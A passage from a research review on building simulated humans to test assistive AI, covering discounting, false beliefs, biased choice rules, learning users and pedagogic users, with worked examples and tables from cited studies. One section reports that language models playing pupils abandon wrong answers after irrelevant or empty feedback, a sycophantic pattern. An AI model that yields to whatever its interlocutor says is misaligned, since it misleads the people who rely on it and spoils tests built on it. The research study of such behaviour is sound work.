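| Noise in the chance of progress | −5.82 | −15.24 | −19.38 | −17.85 |
| Wrong distance to quitting | −10.11 | −15.62 | −27.27 | −24.52 |
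| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.80 | −24.52 |

The chain also stayed ahead at both noise levels when the noise was in the five remaining numbers. The paper reports nine wins out of twelve at the low level, but its table shows the chain with the better average in ten. The assistant loses 50 points when a person quits, so the gap of about 8 points at low discount noise would correspond to roughly 16 fewer people in 100 quitting, if quitting accounted for all of it. At high discount noise, the gap is half a point, with a margin of error of about 4 on each side, so the chain has no clear advantage.

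Even the low level of noise in the burden removed the advantage. The oracle assistant also struggled, so the chain does not account for all of the −35.96. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that modelling the burden well is particularly important, and suggest that apps track predictors of it, such as mood.

The noise ranges make this conclusion less secure. For every kind of reward, the program drew values up to 0.5 above or below the person's average at the low level and up to 2.5 at the high level. Average burdens lay between −1 and −0.2, and average goal rewards between 5 and 15. Even low noise is therefore nearly as large as a typical burden, while high noise is only a quarter of a typical goal reward. At the high level, a man whose burden averages −0.6 has daily values between −3.1 and +1.9, and he finds exercise pleasant on 38% of days. An intervention that lowers the burden by 0.4 can't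 do much against variation that large. Burden may come out worst because it matters most, or because Nofshin and colleagues disturbed it most in proportion to its size. Scaling the noise to each number's normal spread among patients would separate the two explanations.

Noise in the probabilities reached 0.1 in either direction at the low level and 0.5 at the high level. Nofshin and colleagues give no separate range for the discount factor. If it was the same, someone with an average discount factor of 0.9 would draw values between 0.4 and 1.4 at the high level. Values above 1 make no sense in this model, and capping them at 1 would lower the average to 0.82. High discount noise would then have made patient people more impatient overall, as well as more erratic.

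Otherwise the noise averages to zero, so the assistant can be right about a person in general and wrong about him on a particular day. The chain it fits also has a parameter for random choices, which can absorb some of the variation. These experiments therefore test day-to-day changes in mood more than a lasting error about the person. Giving the simulated people a permanently lower discount factor wouldn't test a lasting error either, because the assistant estimates each person's discount factor from his behaviour and could correct itself. To study a lasting error, the experimenter has to prevent that correction. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) does so in a different setting. The assistant computes a plan once from wrong parameter values, then follows it in a simulation that uses the true ones, with 80 runs for each size of error. The plan withstood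 moderate errors.

The wrong distances are the only lasting errors in the table of Nofshin and colleagues, and the chain does badly most consistently on them. The person in these experiments moves on an eight-by-five grid, and the goal lies one row (low) or four rows (high) away from where a chain could represent it. No single number then gives both his distance from recovery and his distance from giving up, so the assistant has to get one of them wrong. Getting the distance to the goal wrong did more damage, and at the high level it was the only condition in the study where the chain fell clearly behind a rival. An app would make this kind of mistake if it counted completed sessions while the patient judged his progress by whether he could lift a kettle. It would then misplace all three windows every day.

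The averages also include only simulated people who could reach the goal with the oracle's help. Nofshin and colleagues report that this reduces noise and leaves the ranking of methods unchanged, but it hides how much an assistant bothers people it cannot help. The five comparison methods don't include an assistant that never intervenes, so the table cannot show whether anyone would have been better off without the app. By the sixth episode, the assistant has already been through five attempts with the same person. A patient who deletes the app during the first attempt won't reach the sixth, so only the first-episode score is relevant to him.

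Each experiment changed one thing, and the paper acknowledges that it did not examine how several errors compound. The paper also assumes that an intervention works as well the fiftieth time as the first, although habituation is well documented in digital health.

Nofshin and colleagues used no human participants and describe the chain as psychologically unverified. Chess provides some evidence that planning around a human model can help real people. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) used models trained on large numbers of human games to decide when to intervene and what to recommend. When the number of interventions was limited, this helped players more than recommending the objectively best moves, both in simulation and in a study with people, and weak and intermediate players benefited most. The advantage shrank when interventions were frequent, because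 the games became less like those the players would have produced themselves. The study did not involve a burden that lasts for weeks, such as a sore shoulder, so it does not test the chain's account of burden and discounting.

### Hyperbolic discounting

All the simulated people so far discount exponentially, by the same factor for each step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + κt), where κ measures impatience. With κ = 1 the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the first step of waiting halves a reward's value and the third takes off only a quarter of what is left. Extensive research in the behavioural sciences finds that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Nofshin and colleagues left it for future work, so their results don't show how the chain performs when people discount this way.

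The most important consequence of hyperbolic discounting is preference reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a small example. Buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising at the next step has a value of −16, and the benefit one step later has a value of 30. With κ = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once he is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. The only change is that the effort is now immediate. An exponential discounter cannot reverse his preference this way, because he buys the membership only if exercising afterwards has a positive value for him, and that value is still positive when he gets there.

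An experimenter has to specify more than κ, because such a person may or may not foresee his own change of mind. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types. A resolute person sticks to his original plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership, expecting to use it, and goes home. A sophisticated one predicts that he would go home and doesn't buy it. All three have the same rewards and discounting, but the naive man needs support at the gym, the sophisticated man has to know beforehand that support will come, and the resolute man needs none. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as helping. The naive man wants to exercise when he buys the membership and later wants to go home, so a score based on one preference will penalise an assistant that serves the other.

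The case of the naive gym member shows that the assistant may fail to find a suitable chain even when one exists. The best help for him is nothing at the first step and support at the second, where lowering the cost of exercise from 16 to 14 would be enough. An assistant using a certain chain would give exactly this help, but in that chain he would not buy the membership without help. When he buys it unaided, the purchase is evidence against that chain and for chains in which he needs no help, so the assistant would leave him alone just when he gives up.

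Hyperbolic discounting can also go unnoticed in the original chain. Take the same goal reward of 10 and burden of −1, suppose that a skipped day costs nothing, and give a naive man hyperbolic weights with κ = 1. Three steps from the goal, starting today is worth 10/4 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.67 to him, and starting tomorrow is worth 10/5 − (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.92. So he decides to start tomorrow, and tomorrow he makes the same decision. Two steps from the goal, he prefers to start today. An exponential discounter never procrastinates like this, because a day's delay multiplies the value of the plan by γ, so a plan worth starting is worth starting at once.

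The procrastinator, the impatient man and the man in pain all exercise only when they are within two steps of the goal. Lowering the burden by 0.9 would get the procrastinator to exercise from as far as nine steps away, compared with five for the impatient man and three for the man in pain. The procrastinator would make a useful test human because he matches the other two in everything an app can observe without intervening. If an assistant serves him worse, the shape of his discounting must be the cause. A simple question might also distinguish him from the impatient man. Three steps from the goal, the procrastinator sincerely intends to start tomorrow, whereas the impatient man thinks the programme isn't worth the trouble.

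An assistant that knows a person discounts hyperbolically still can't generally work out from his behaviour alone, even with unlimited observations, what he would choose if he were consistent. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, whatever the person's true rewards, other rewards would produce identical behaviour but have a different best policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two ways of discounting agree about the first step of delay. Like their result on wrong discount factors, this one covers every conceivable reward function, so it may be too pessimistic about an assistant that considers only a few plausible goals.

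### Present bias and abandonment

A simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting gives full weight to the present and multiplies everything later by one factor, the present bias β. The full version, which *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) describes, adds an ordinary discount rate. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) uses present bias in a model of planning. A person moves through a graph of tasks towards a reward, and at each point he chooses the route with the lowest perceived cost, counting the next task in full and later tasks at β times their cost. If even that perceived cost exceeds β times the reward, he abandons the project. The model reproduces both procrastination and giving up halfway.

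Theorists have studied the difference between a lasting bias and a fluctuating one. *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) lets β vary from step to step. According to *Inconsistent Planning* (2021), work on independently redrawn biases found that the person's worst-case wasted effort either stays within a constant factor or grows exponentially, depending on the distribution of β. A fluctuating bias is therefore not necessarily milder than a lasting one, and an experimenter would need to test an assistant with both.

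Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, add a helper who can remove tasks from the graph or insert new ones. In their example, an engineer with β = 0.5 has to deliver software, and his team leader wants him to evaluate it thoroughly first. The reward is 36, which feels like 18 to him. The thorough route has three tasks that cost 10 each, which feels like 20, so he won't take it. The team leader removes his favourite shortcut and adds a link, at a cost of 1, from an easier route to the thorough one. The easier route costs 10, 8 and 8, which feels like exactly 18, so he starts it. After the first task, crossing over feels like 1 + 20/2 = 11 and carrying on feels like 8 + 8/2 = 12, so he crosses over and does the evaluation. At the start, this path would have felt like 20.5, and he would have refused it.

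The team leader knows β exactly, as helpers in this theory do, so the example describes an oracle assistant. With the same costs, the plan works only if β is at least 0.5 and below about 0.58, so a small error in the leader's estimate of β can make it fail. At 0.49 the engineer finds even the easier route too costly and abandons the project before the first task. At 0.6 he stays on the easier route to the end and skips the evaluation.

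## Changing beliefs, perception and planning

People often don't know what their actions will do, unlike the patient who skips his exercises and the engineer who skips his evaluation. A dynamics belief is what a person thinks an action will do. Someone who plans well using a false one can still fail to get the result they wanted.

Suppose a woman has just replaced a powered wheelchair that pulled to the left. To compensate, she had got used to pushing the joystick one notch further right than she wanted to go. The new chair goes where she points it. She wants to go through a door straight ahead, and there is another door to the right. Out of habit, she pushes right. The chair's built-in assistant assumes that she knows how it steers, so it infers that she wants the right-hand door.

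In this example, the joystick has three positions (straight, right and hard right). The position that she thinks leads to her door is worth 1 to her, the others are worth 0, and β is 3. An assistant that starts undecided gives the right-hand door a probability of 95% after one push and 99.8% after two, so more evidence increases its confidence in the wrong door. If it used her actual belief in the same formula, one push would give 95% to the door straight ahead. Her pushes alone can't show which reading is right, because a woman who understood the chair and wanted the right-hand door would push the same way.

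### Learning what a user believes

One solution is to watch her first on tasks where the goal is known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a user makes Boltzmann choices with β = 1, based on the values

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability she assigns to reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s, and V is a smoothed version of the best value available in a state. The program takes the reward R for each training task as input and searches for the single T, shared by all the tasks, that makes her observed actions most probable. One task is too few, because a T in which every action leads to the target could then explain anything she did.

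Once the assistant has T, it doesn't need to know which door she wants. It works out where she expects each command to lead and carries out the command that really leads there, so when she pushes right, the chair goes straight on.

Reddy and colleagues tried this first on simulated users with known false beliefs. On a seven-by-seven grid, one user confused her four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, and another confused them differently in different places. The program learned the first user's beliefs more easily, and became more accurate as it saw more tasks. A third user steered a point towards a target as if there were no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The program worked out her belief, and with its help she tended to steer the point directly to the target.

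They also tested the wheelchair's mistake. A standard inference program failed to learn what the user wanted when it assumed that she understood her buttons. It succeeded when it used her belief about the dynamics, learned beforehand on known tasks. A program that tried to learn her belief and her reward at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than the one that learned the belief first.

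Then twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. The assistant used a belief fitted to the unassisted play of earlier participants, who had played as if the game were slower and its forces weaker than they really were. With help, people landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

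The study shows that the assistance worked, but gives weaker evidence that correcting a false belief was the reason. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study had no comparison condition that only slowed the lander. Reddy and colleagues mention another possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much thought. Explaining gravity would help a player with a false belief, but perhaps not one who was saving effort, so an experimenter should treat these as two different test humans.

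Hong and colleagues varied the size of the false belief. In their grid mazes, each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, but the simulated human underestimates this chance. As her estimate falls towards zero, she increasingly heads for a distant goal past lava traps instead of taking a safe reward nearby. An observer who assumes she knows the true odds will overestimate how much she values the goal.

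The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in her belief, and it grew fastest in the maze where the false belief changed her behaviour most. The change in behaviour was therefore a better guide to the error in the inferred reward than the size of the false belief was. An experimenter who reports only that a simulated human underestimates the risk by ten percentage points leaves out how much this changes her behaviour. Hong and colleagues also prove that the change in behaviour is at most proportional to the error in belief, but the constant is very large (1,000 with five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9).

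### A robot car and eight altered drivers

Swamy and colleagues' merging experiment has the most varied set of perturbations to perception and planning. A robot car is in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. A simulated driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of her and she slows down to make room. If it waits for her to pass, it loses time. The robot maximizes its own reward, not hers, so it isn't strictly an assistive agent, but it depends on a human model in the same way.

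The original driver plans five steps ahead. She weighs her progress against the risk of hitting another car, leaving her lane or the road, and accelerating or turning too sharply. She also knows what the robot plans to do, which is an optimistic assumption for any driver.

The researchers compared two main ways to predict her. The reward-based method assumes she maximises a reward made up of these concerns, and estimates how much weight she gives each. The other method fits a neural network to her behaviour without assuming she wants anything. Both began with recordings of her driving alone.

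The reward-based robot tended to merge in front of her from the start. Its model included her wish to avoid collisions, so it predicted that she would slow down if the robot moved over. The network's training data had no examples of her reacting to anyone, so it predicted that she would drive on, and the robot waited. Letting that robot gather its own data didn't help, because it never cut in and so never recorded her giving way. The network performed as well as the reward-based model only when the researchers added examples from a robot that could already predict her responses, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

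Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver in eight ways. In one test, they trained the robots with the original driver and evaluated them with the altered drivers. The table gives the results for seven of the altered drivers. The eighth minds cars in her own lane more than cars beside her.

| Altered driver | Difference from the original | Result for robots trained on the original |
|---|---|---|
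| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Reward-based robot scores higher than with the original; network predicts poorly and its robot does badly |
| Limited | Has half the limits on acceleration and turning | Same as for the short-sighted driver |
| Panicking | Has the halved limits, and stops at once when a car is less than two car lengths behind | Same as for the short-sighted driver |
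| Obstructed view | Sees only cars inside a double cone with an angle of 45° | Reward-based robot does better than the network |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot | Reward-based robot does better than the network |
| Over-cautious | Swerves out of her lane if the robot angles slightly towards it | Both do about as well as before |
| Uneasy about blind spots | Dislikes having a car in her blind spot, which the robot's model omits | Both do about as well as before |

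The reward-based method looks robust, but five of the seven changes hardly challenged it. The first three produce slow drivers, who make merging easier, and the over-cautious and uneasy drivers behave much like the original. The obstructed view and the aggression are the harder tests.

Whether a perturbation is hard also depends on the task. Planning only one step ahead made this driver easier to deal with, but the short-sighted human in *Human irrationality* caused serious problems for the assistant because it had to infer her goal from her route.

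### When a wrong prediction gives a better plan

In another test, Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on data from each altered driver. The network never outperformed the reward-based method, even though that method relied on a wrong model of how the driver behaves. With the aggressive driver, more data did not improve the network's results.

This happens because the robot's planner looks only a few steps ahead. In an invented example, a robot that merges in front of the aggressive driver loses 6 points for a dangerously close pass, then gains 1 point per step for 20 steps, for a total of 14. Waiting gains nothing. If the robot counts only five steps and predicts the driver correctly, it values the merge at 5 − 6 = −1, so it waits. If it wrongly expects her to slow down, it might expect to lose only 2 points and value the merge at 5 − 2 = 3. This error offsets the short planning horizon,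 so the robot merges and gains the 14 points.

The robot in the experiment benefited from its wrong prediction in this way. Swamy and colleagues warn that a wrong model combined with a short planning horizon could do especially badly in another environment, and they expect networks with enough data to do better in general. The robot's advantage also depends on their reward function, which counts a bold merge in front of an aggressive driver as a success. If the designers had penalized close passes more heavily, the accurate robot's decision to wait might have been the better one.

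So prediction error is a poor stand-in for harm to the task. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, give examples from driving. A robot car that wrongly expects parked cars to turn may drive just as well as before, but one that wrongly expects a stranded truck to move may hit it. To tell such cases apart, they look back at each decision and calculate

regret = max R(a, h) − R(â, h)

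where h is what the people actually did, â is what the robot did, and the maximum runs over everything else it could have done. In one comparison, a collision with a stopped truck and an aggressive swerve at a junction had nearly the same regret (11.4 and 11.7). The researchers therefore also compare how probable the best action and the chosen action would be for a planner that knew what the people were going to do. On that scale the collision came out clearly worse, at 0.56 against 0.34. When they retrained the robot's predictor on only the high-regret 23% of its driving data, the results were competitive with retraining on all of it.

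This measure holds people's actions fixed, so it misses a kind of loss that matters for assistance. For example, the robot waits behind the original driver because its network predicts that she won't give way. She doesn't give way, because the robot never moves over. Given what she did, merging would have caused a crash, so the measure assigns no regret to waiting. Yet she would have slowed down if the robot had moved over. To detect that loss, the experimenter has to run the simulated human again with a different assistant and let her respond.

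### Checking that a perturbation matters

In an earlier version of the merging study, the robot came up behind the driver and tried to get her to move out of its lane. Swamy and colleagues noticed that almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan, because she also moved over in most of the wrong predictions. They redesigned the task so that her response to the robot would matter more. An experimenter can check for this problem before testing any assistant, because the content of a wrong human model can only do harm if the assistant should help differently under the true model.

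The check uses two oracle assistants, one for the original human and one for the altered human. Write S(i, j) for the average score when the oracle for human i helps human j, with 0 for the original and 1 for the altered human. Then

gap = S(1, 1) − S(0, 1)

is what it costs to have a perfect model of the wrong person. If the gap is near zero, the perturbation may change her behaviour a great deal, but the old help is still as good as any. The gap is a better test than counting how often the two oracles choose different actions, since different actions can be equally good.

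The same scores can separate a change in difficulty from a loss of help. Suppose an oracle for the original driver scores 100 with her and 118 with a slower driver, while the slower driver's own oracle scores 120. The raw score rose by 18 because the task became 20 points easier and the wrong model lost 2 points. Normalised scoring already needs an oracle for every test human, so the only extra work is running the original driver's oracle with each of the other test humans.

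For this check, each oracle should be given a model of how the person acts for every possible goal, but should still have to infer the actual goal from the person's actions. In the wheelchair example, an oracle that was told which door the woman wanted would take her there whatever she believed about the joystick. The gap would then be zero, and the experimenter would discard a dangerous perturbation.

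Suppose she wants each door on half her trips and never slips. The original oracle treats "right" and "hard right" as requests for the right-hand door. With the old chair's habits, she pushes right for the door ahead and hard right for the other, so this oracle always takes her to the right-hand door and is correct on half the trips. Her own oracle is always correct, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If she instead understood the chair but waited twice as long between pushes, her behaviour would look very different, but the gap would be zero, provided that speed doesn't count. The false belief would also produce no gap in a corridor with one door, because both oracles would take her to that door.

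An assistant can fail even when the gap is zero. Merging in front was still a good plan with the slower drivers, but the network had not been trained on such driving and its predictions failed. A perturbation with no gap is a good way to isolate this failure to handle unfamiliar input, because the wrong human model can't be the cause.

A negative gap means that one of the oracles isn't a true oracle. In the invented merge, a robot that predicts the aggressive driver perfectly but plans only five steps ahead could do worse than one that predicts her wrongly. The experimenter should then fix the planner before drawing conclusions about human models. Keeping only the perturbations with large gaps biases the average, and so does leaving out tasks on which all assistants score alike.

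### Users who are mistaken about the situation

People can also understand what their actions do but be wrong about the state of the world. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 390 test cases in which a simulated user's request rests on such a mistake. For example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing.

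GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions averaged about 24 out of 100 when the researchers simply asked for help, and 37 when they told the model to first work out the user's beliefs and background and then use them. Telling it to reason step by step raised the average only to 26, so the gain did not come just from thinking longer. Models' average scores fell when they were given a different user's beliefs and background. One of the six models compared also graded the answers, but human experts agreed with its grades for solutions in 83% of a sample.

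Such mistakes are also common outside the laboratory. In an exploratory analysis of real conversations with coding assistants, Ruan and colleagues judged 47% of instructions to be incomplete or wrong for the task. The assistants recognised the problem and adapted to it in only 19.1% of those cases.

Every case in *BASIS* contains a mistake that matters, so the test does not penalise an assistant that corrects people constantly. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also tests for restraint. A man in a simulated home wrongly believes that he knows where an apple is. The robot should keep quiet while he does something else, and fetch the apple from the refrigerator only once his mistake stops him from finding it. This applies the idea of the gap to a single moment, since the robot should act on a false belief only when that belief changes what help is best. *MindHelper*'s own system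 intervened correctly 36.6% of the time and completed 14.4% of tasks, while vision-language models used directly stayed below 12.1% and 3.8%. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) has a robot list the objects whose positions a person is wrong about, then mention only those relevant to the current activity.

A language model playing a person with a false belief may not keep that belief, which can spoil the perturbation. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had models play pupils who had given a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. A pupil with a real misconception should correct the answer mainly after feedback that addresses it. In one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the right answer 91% of the time after feedback on the actual misconception, 89% after feedback on a different one,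 and 73% when the teacher said only that the answer was wrong. A test using such a pupil would barely distinguish a tutor who identifies the misconception from one who misdiagnoses it.

The prompts gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had no stated belief to stay consistent with. Stating the misconception might help, but the experiment didn't test that. Do and colleagues did get better results by training models on examples of pupils who changed their minds only for the right reason. This increased the difference between the models' responses to relevant and irrelevant feedback by as much as 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1.

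*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users push back more when an assistant challenges them, whereas the main simulated user in the study mostly disputed only what it judged to be wrong. An assistant that bluntly tells the programmer he has misread his error message could therefore meet less resistance in simulation than from a real programmer who is sure he is right.

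## Changing choice rules, biases and learning

Someone who understands her situation perfectly may still choose badly, for example because losses weigh on her more than gains. To simulate such a person, an experimenter takes the calculation that a perfect planner would make and changes one part of it. For a perfect planner, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

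Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, r is the reward for that step, and the maximum picks out the best action. *Human irrationality* lists biases that changing each part of this equation would produce.

| Part changed | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Better actions become more likely, not certain | Makes random slips (Boltzmann choice) |
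| The probabilities | Raise each to the power n and rescale | With a large n, treats the likeliest outcome as certain |
| The probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimist if ω is above 0, pessimist if below |
| The reward | Shrink large amounts and multiply losses by c | Loss-averse if c is large |
| Adding present and future reward | Take a maximum instead | Judges an experience by its best moment |
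| The future value | Lower γ, or look only h steps ahead | Short-sighted |

Suppose a woman with a stiff knee is deciding whether to try a harder exercise. Half the time it goes well, which is worth 10 to her, and half the time it causes a painful setback, worth −6. Trying it is worth 2 on average and not trying it is worth 0, so a perfect planner tries it.

A pessimist with ω = −0.1 acts as if the chance of success were 17% instead of 50%. The exercise then seems worth −3.3 to her, so she refuses. A loss-averse woman knows the chances are even, but she feels a gain of x as log(1 + x) and a loss of x as −c log(1 + x). With c = 1.5, the exercise is worth 0.5 × 2.40 − 0.5 × 2.92 = −0.26 to her, so she refuses too.

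If an app offered a prize that raised the value of success to 20, the exercise would be worth 0.06 to the loss-averse woman, enough to persuade her. The pessimist would be even less willing (−4.2), because in this formula a bigger prize makes success seem less likely. Real pessimists may not behave that way, so an experimenter should check a formula for such side effects before blaming an assistant for failing with it.

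Most of these biases have a setting that reproduces the perfect planner, so the experimenter can increase them gradually. The loss-aversion formula has no such setting. Even at c = 1, the logarithm shrinks large amounts, so the woman would take a sure 4 over an even chance of 10 or nothing. To isolate loss aversion, the experimenter has to compare c = 1.5 with c = 1.

The catalogue omits habit, which is easy to add. With probability h the simulated human repeats her usual action, and otherwise she plans. If h is 0.7 and she would choose a new exercise when planning, she still does the old one 70% of the time. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would conclude that she values the old exercise 0.85 units more than the new one. A larger reward for the new exercise would not change her behaviour, which gives an attentive assistant a way to tell habit from preference.

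### The type of bias and its strength

*Human irrationality* measured how well an observer could infer a simulated human's rewards, mainly in small random decision problems and a grid world. An observer that assumed a biased human was noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. A test should therefore include an assistant that never learns from the human. If it outperforms the other assistants, they are drawing harmful conclusions from the human's behaviour.

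Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often allowed much better inference than assuming Boltzmann choice. Confusing a low discount factor with a short planning horizon, both forms of short-sightedness, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann choice. An assistant designed for one bias may therefore look robust if the experimenter varies only the strength of that bias, so she learns more by also testing a different type.

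A biased person's preferences can also be easier to infer than a rational person's. In a driving task with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever set she had. An observer who knew her planning horizon gained only 0.004 nats of information about her preferences from watching her, out of a possible 1.386. The observer gained 0.696 nats from a driver who planned three steps ahead, because her manoeuvres depended on how much she wanted to go fast. An assistant's raw score may therefore rise when the experimenter adds a bias.

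### People who are still learning what they like

Someone trying out ways to arrange her desk doesn't yet know which one will suit her. A robot that treats her early requests as settled preferences may stop her from finding out. Chan and colleagues studied this problem with a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

Their version has four options and 50 rounds. Each option gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. In every round, the human requests an option, the assistant chooses one, which may differ from the request, and the human sees the reward. The assistant sees the human's requests but never the rewards.

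Five of the simulated humans learn, each by a different rule. The epsilon-greedy human picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise asks for the option with the best average so far. The win-stay-lose-shift human repeats an option that has just given a reward and otherwise switches at random. The Thompson-sampling human asks for each option with a probability equal to her belief that it is the best. The upper-credible-limit human noisily favours options that might still turn out to be very good. The Gittins human follows a nearly optimal rule. A sixth human already knows the best option and departs from it only through random choices.

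Chan and colleagues ran a cross-model test on all six. The table has a row for each assistant and shows how much each human's total reward changed compared with no help.

| Trained on | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Upper limit | Gittins | Knows best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +0.94 | +0.33 | +1.76 | −1.09 | +0.24 |
| Win-stay | −0.60 | +3.75 | +0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | +1.17 |
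| Thompson | −2.18 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +2.51 | −0.77 | +1.24 |
| Upper limit | −2.20 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +2.43 | −0.85 | +1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | +0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| Knows best option | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | +1.28 | −1.50 | +1.46 |

In 16 of the 30 mismatched pairs, the human would have been better off alone. The largest loss came from assuming that an epsilon-greedy human already knows what she wants. Preference-learning systems commonly make that assumption, and here it harmed four of the five learners.

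Training on the epsilon-greedy human produced an assistant that also helped the win-stay, Thompson and upper-limit humans, but the assistants trained on those three all harmed the epsilon-greedy human. Chan and colleagues left the explanation to future work. Perhaps she explores so little that her assistant has to try options for her, while an assistant trained on a more curious person never learns to do so. Consistent with this, in a variant where the assistant could either act or watch, it began by trying options for her. Testing a mismatch in one direction therefore doesn't show what happens in the other. With equal weights, the epsilon-greedy assistant also has the best average in the table (+0.72) and the smallest worst loss.

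The diagonal, where each human is paired with the assistant trained on her, does not always show the best achievable result. The Gittins human loses 0.71 with her own assistant but would have lost nothing with one that granted every request. Chan and colleagues attribute this to approximate training. The Thompson and upper-limit humans also do slightly better with an assistant trained on someone else.

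A person who learns badly alone may be the easiest to help. The win-stay human abandons even the best option whenever it gives no reward. But her assistant, which can't see the rewards, can infer from her next request whether the last round gave one. With its help, her expected loss compared with always having the best option fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Her rule was less useful in variants where the two took turns or the assistant moved first. An experimenter therefore can't rank test humans from easy to hard by how well they do without help.

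Mistakes made while learning can also perpetuate themselves, whereas random slips around a known preference average out. Suppose a woman knows that one desk arrangement satisfies her half the time. A new one would satisfy her nine times in ten but happens to disappoint her on the first day. If she always asks for the arrangement with the best record, she never asks for the new one again. An assistant that follows her most frequent request never tries it either, so her chance of being satisfied each day stays 0.4 lower than it could be.

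*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) combines learning with bias by pairing a risk-averse learner with an assistant that corrects for her caution. Chan and colleagues used no real participants and call the simple learning rules a significant limitation of their study.

### People who act in order to teach

People sometimes choose an action to inform a robot, as the person building with blocks might have done. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that people do this. They call a person literal if she just pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that would inform a robot that assumes she is literal.

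In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn from one walk whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it is certain that grass is not allowed, and if she is actually literal, it is wrong one time in three. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one is only less sure than it could be.

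Milli and Dragan prove a general version. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. Let H₁ be the pedagogic human and R₁ the robot that responds best to her. If U is the payoff that human and robot share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the human it was designed for. The middle one holds because, by assumption, teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring that it is learning. It follows that taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. The proof no longer holds if the robots are not optimal for their human models or if people's teaching makes the outcome worse than not teaching. It also doesn't settle which robot to build, because R₁ may be better overall if nearly everyone teaches.

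They tested the ranking on routes that 60 people had taken through grid worlds in an earlier experiment. Each of three tile colours could be safe or take away two points, so the robot had eight possibilities to choose between. One group earned points only for their own moves. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see their route and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own.

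As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But with teachers, the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot. This contradicts the first inequality. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers. Its human model came from research that had fitted it to these same demonstrations, yet real teachers differed from the model in ways that affected the results.

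Part of the difference was that some people weren't teaching. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated humans who switched between the two styles from action to action. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate when everyone mixed the styles equally, but 90% accurate when each person's mixture was estimated individually, so a test human built from population averages would have hidden most of the loss of accuracy.

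Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot should have beaten the literal one, so people must have departed from the model in some other way. Milli and Dragan don't know what it was. Giving the robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, did not improve its inferences.

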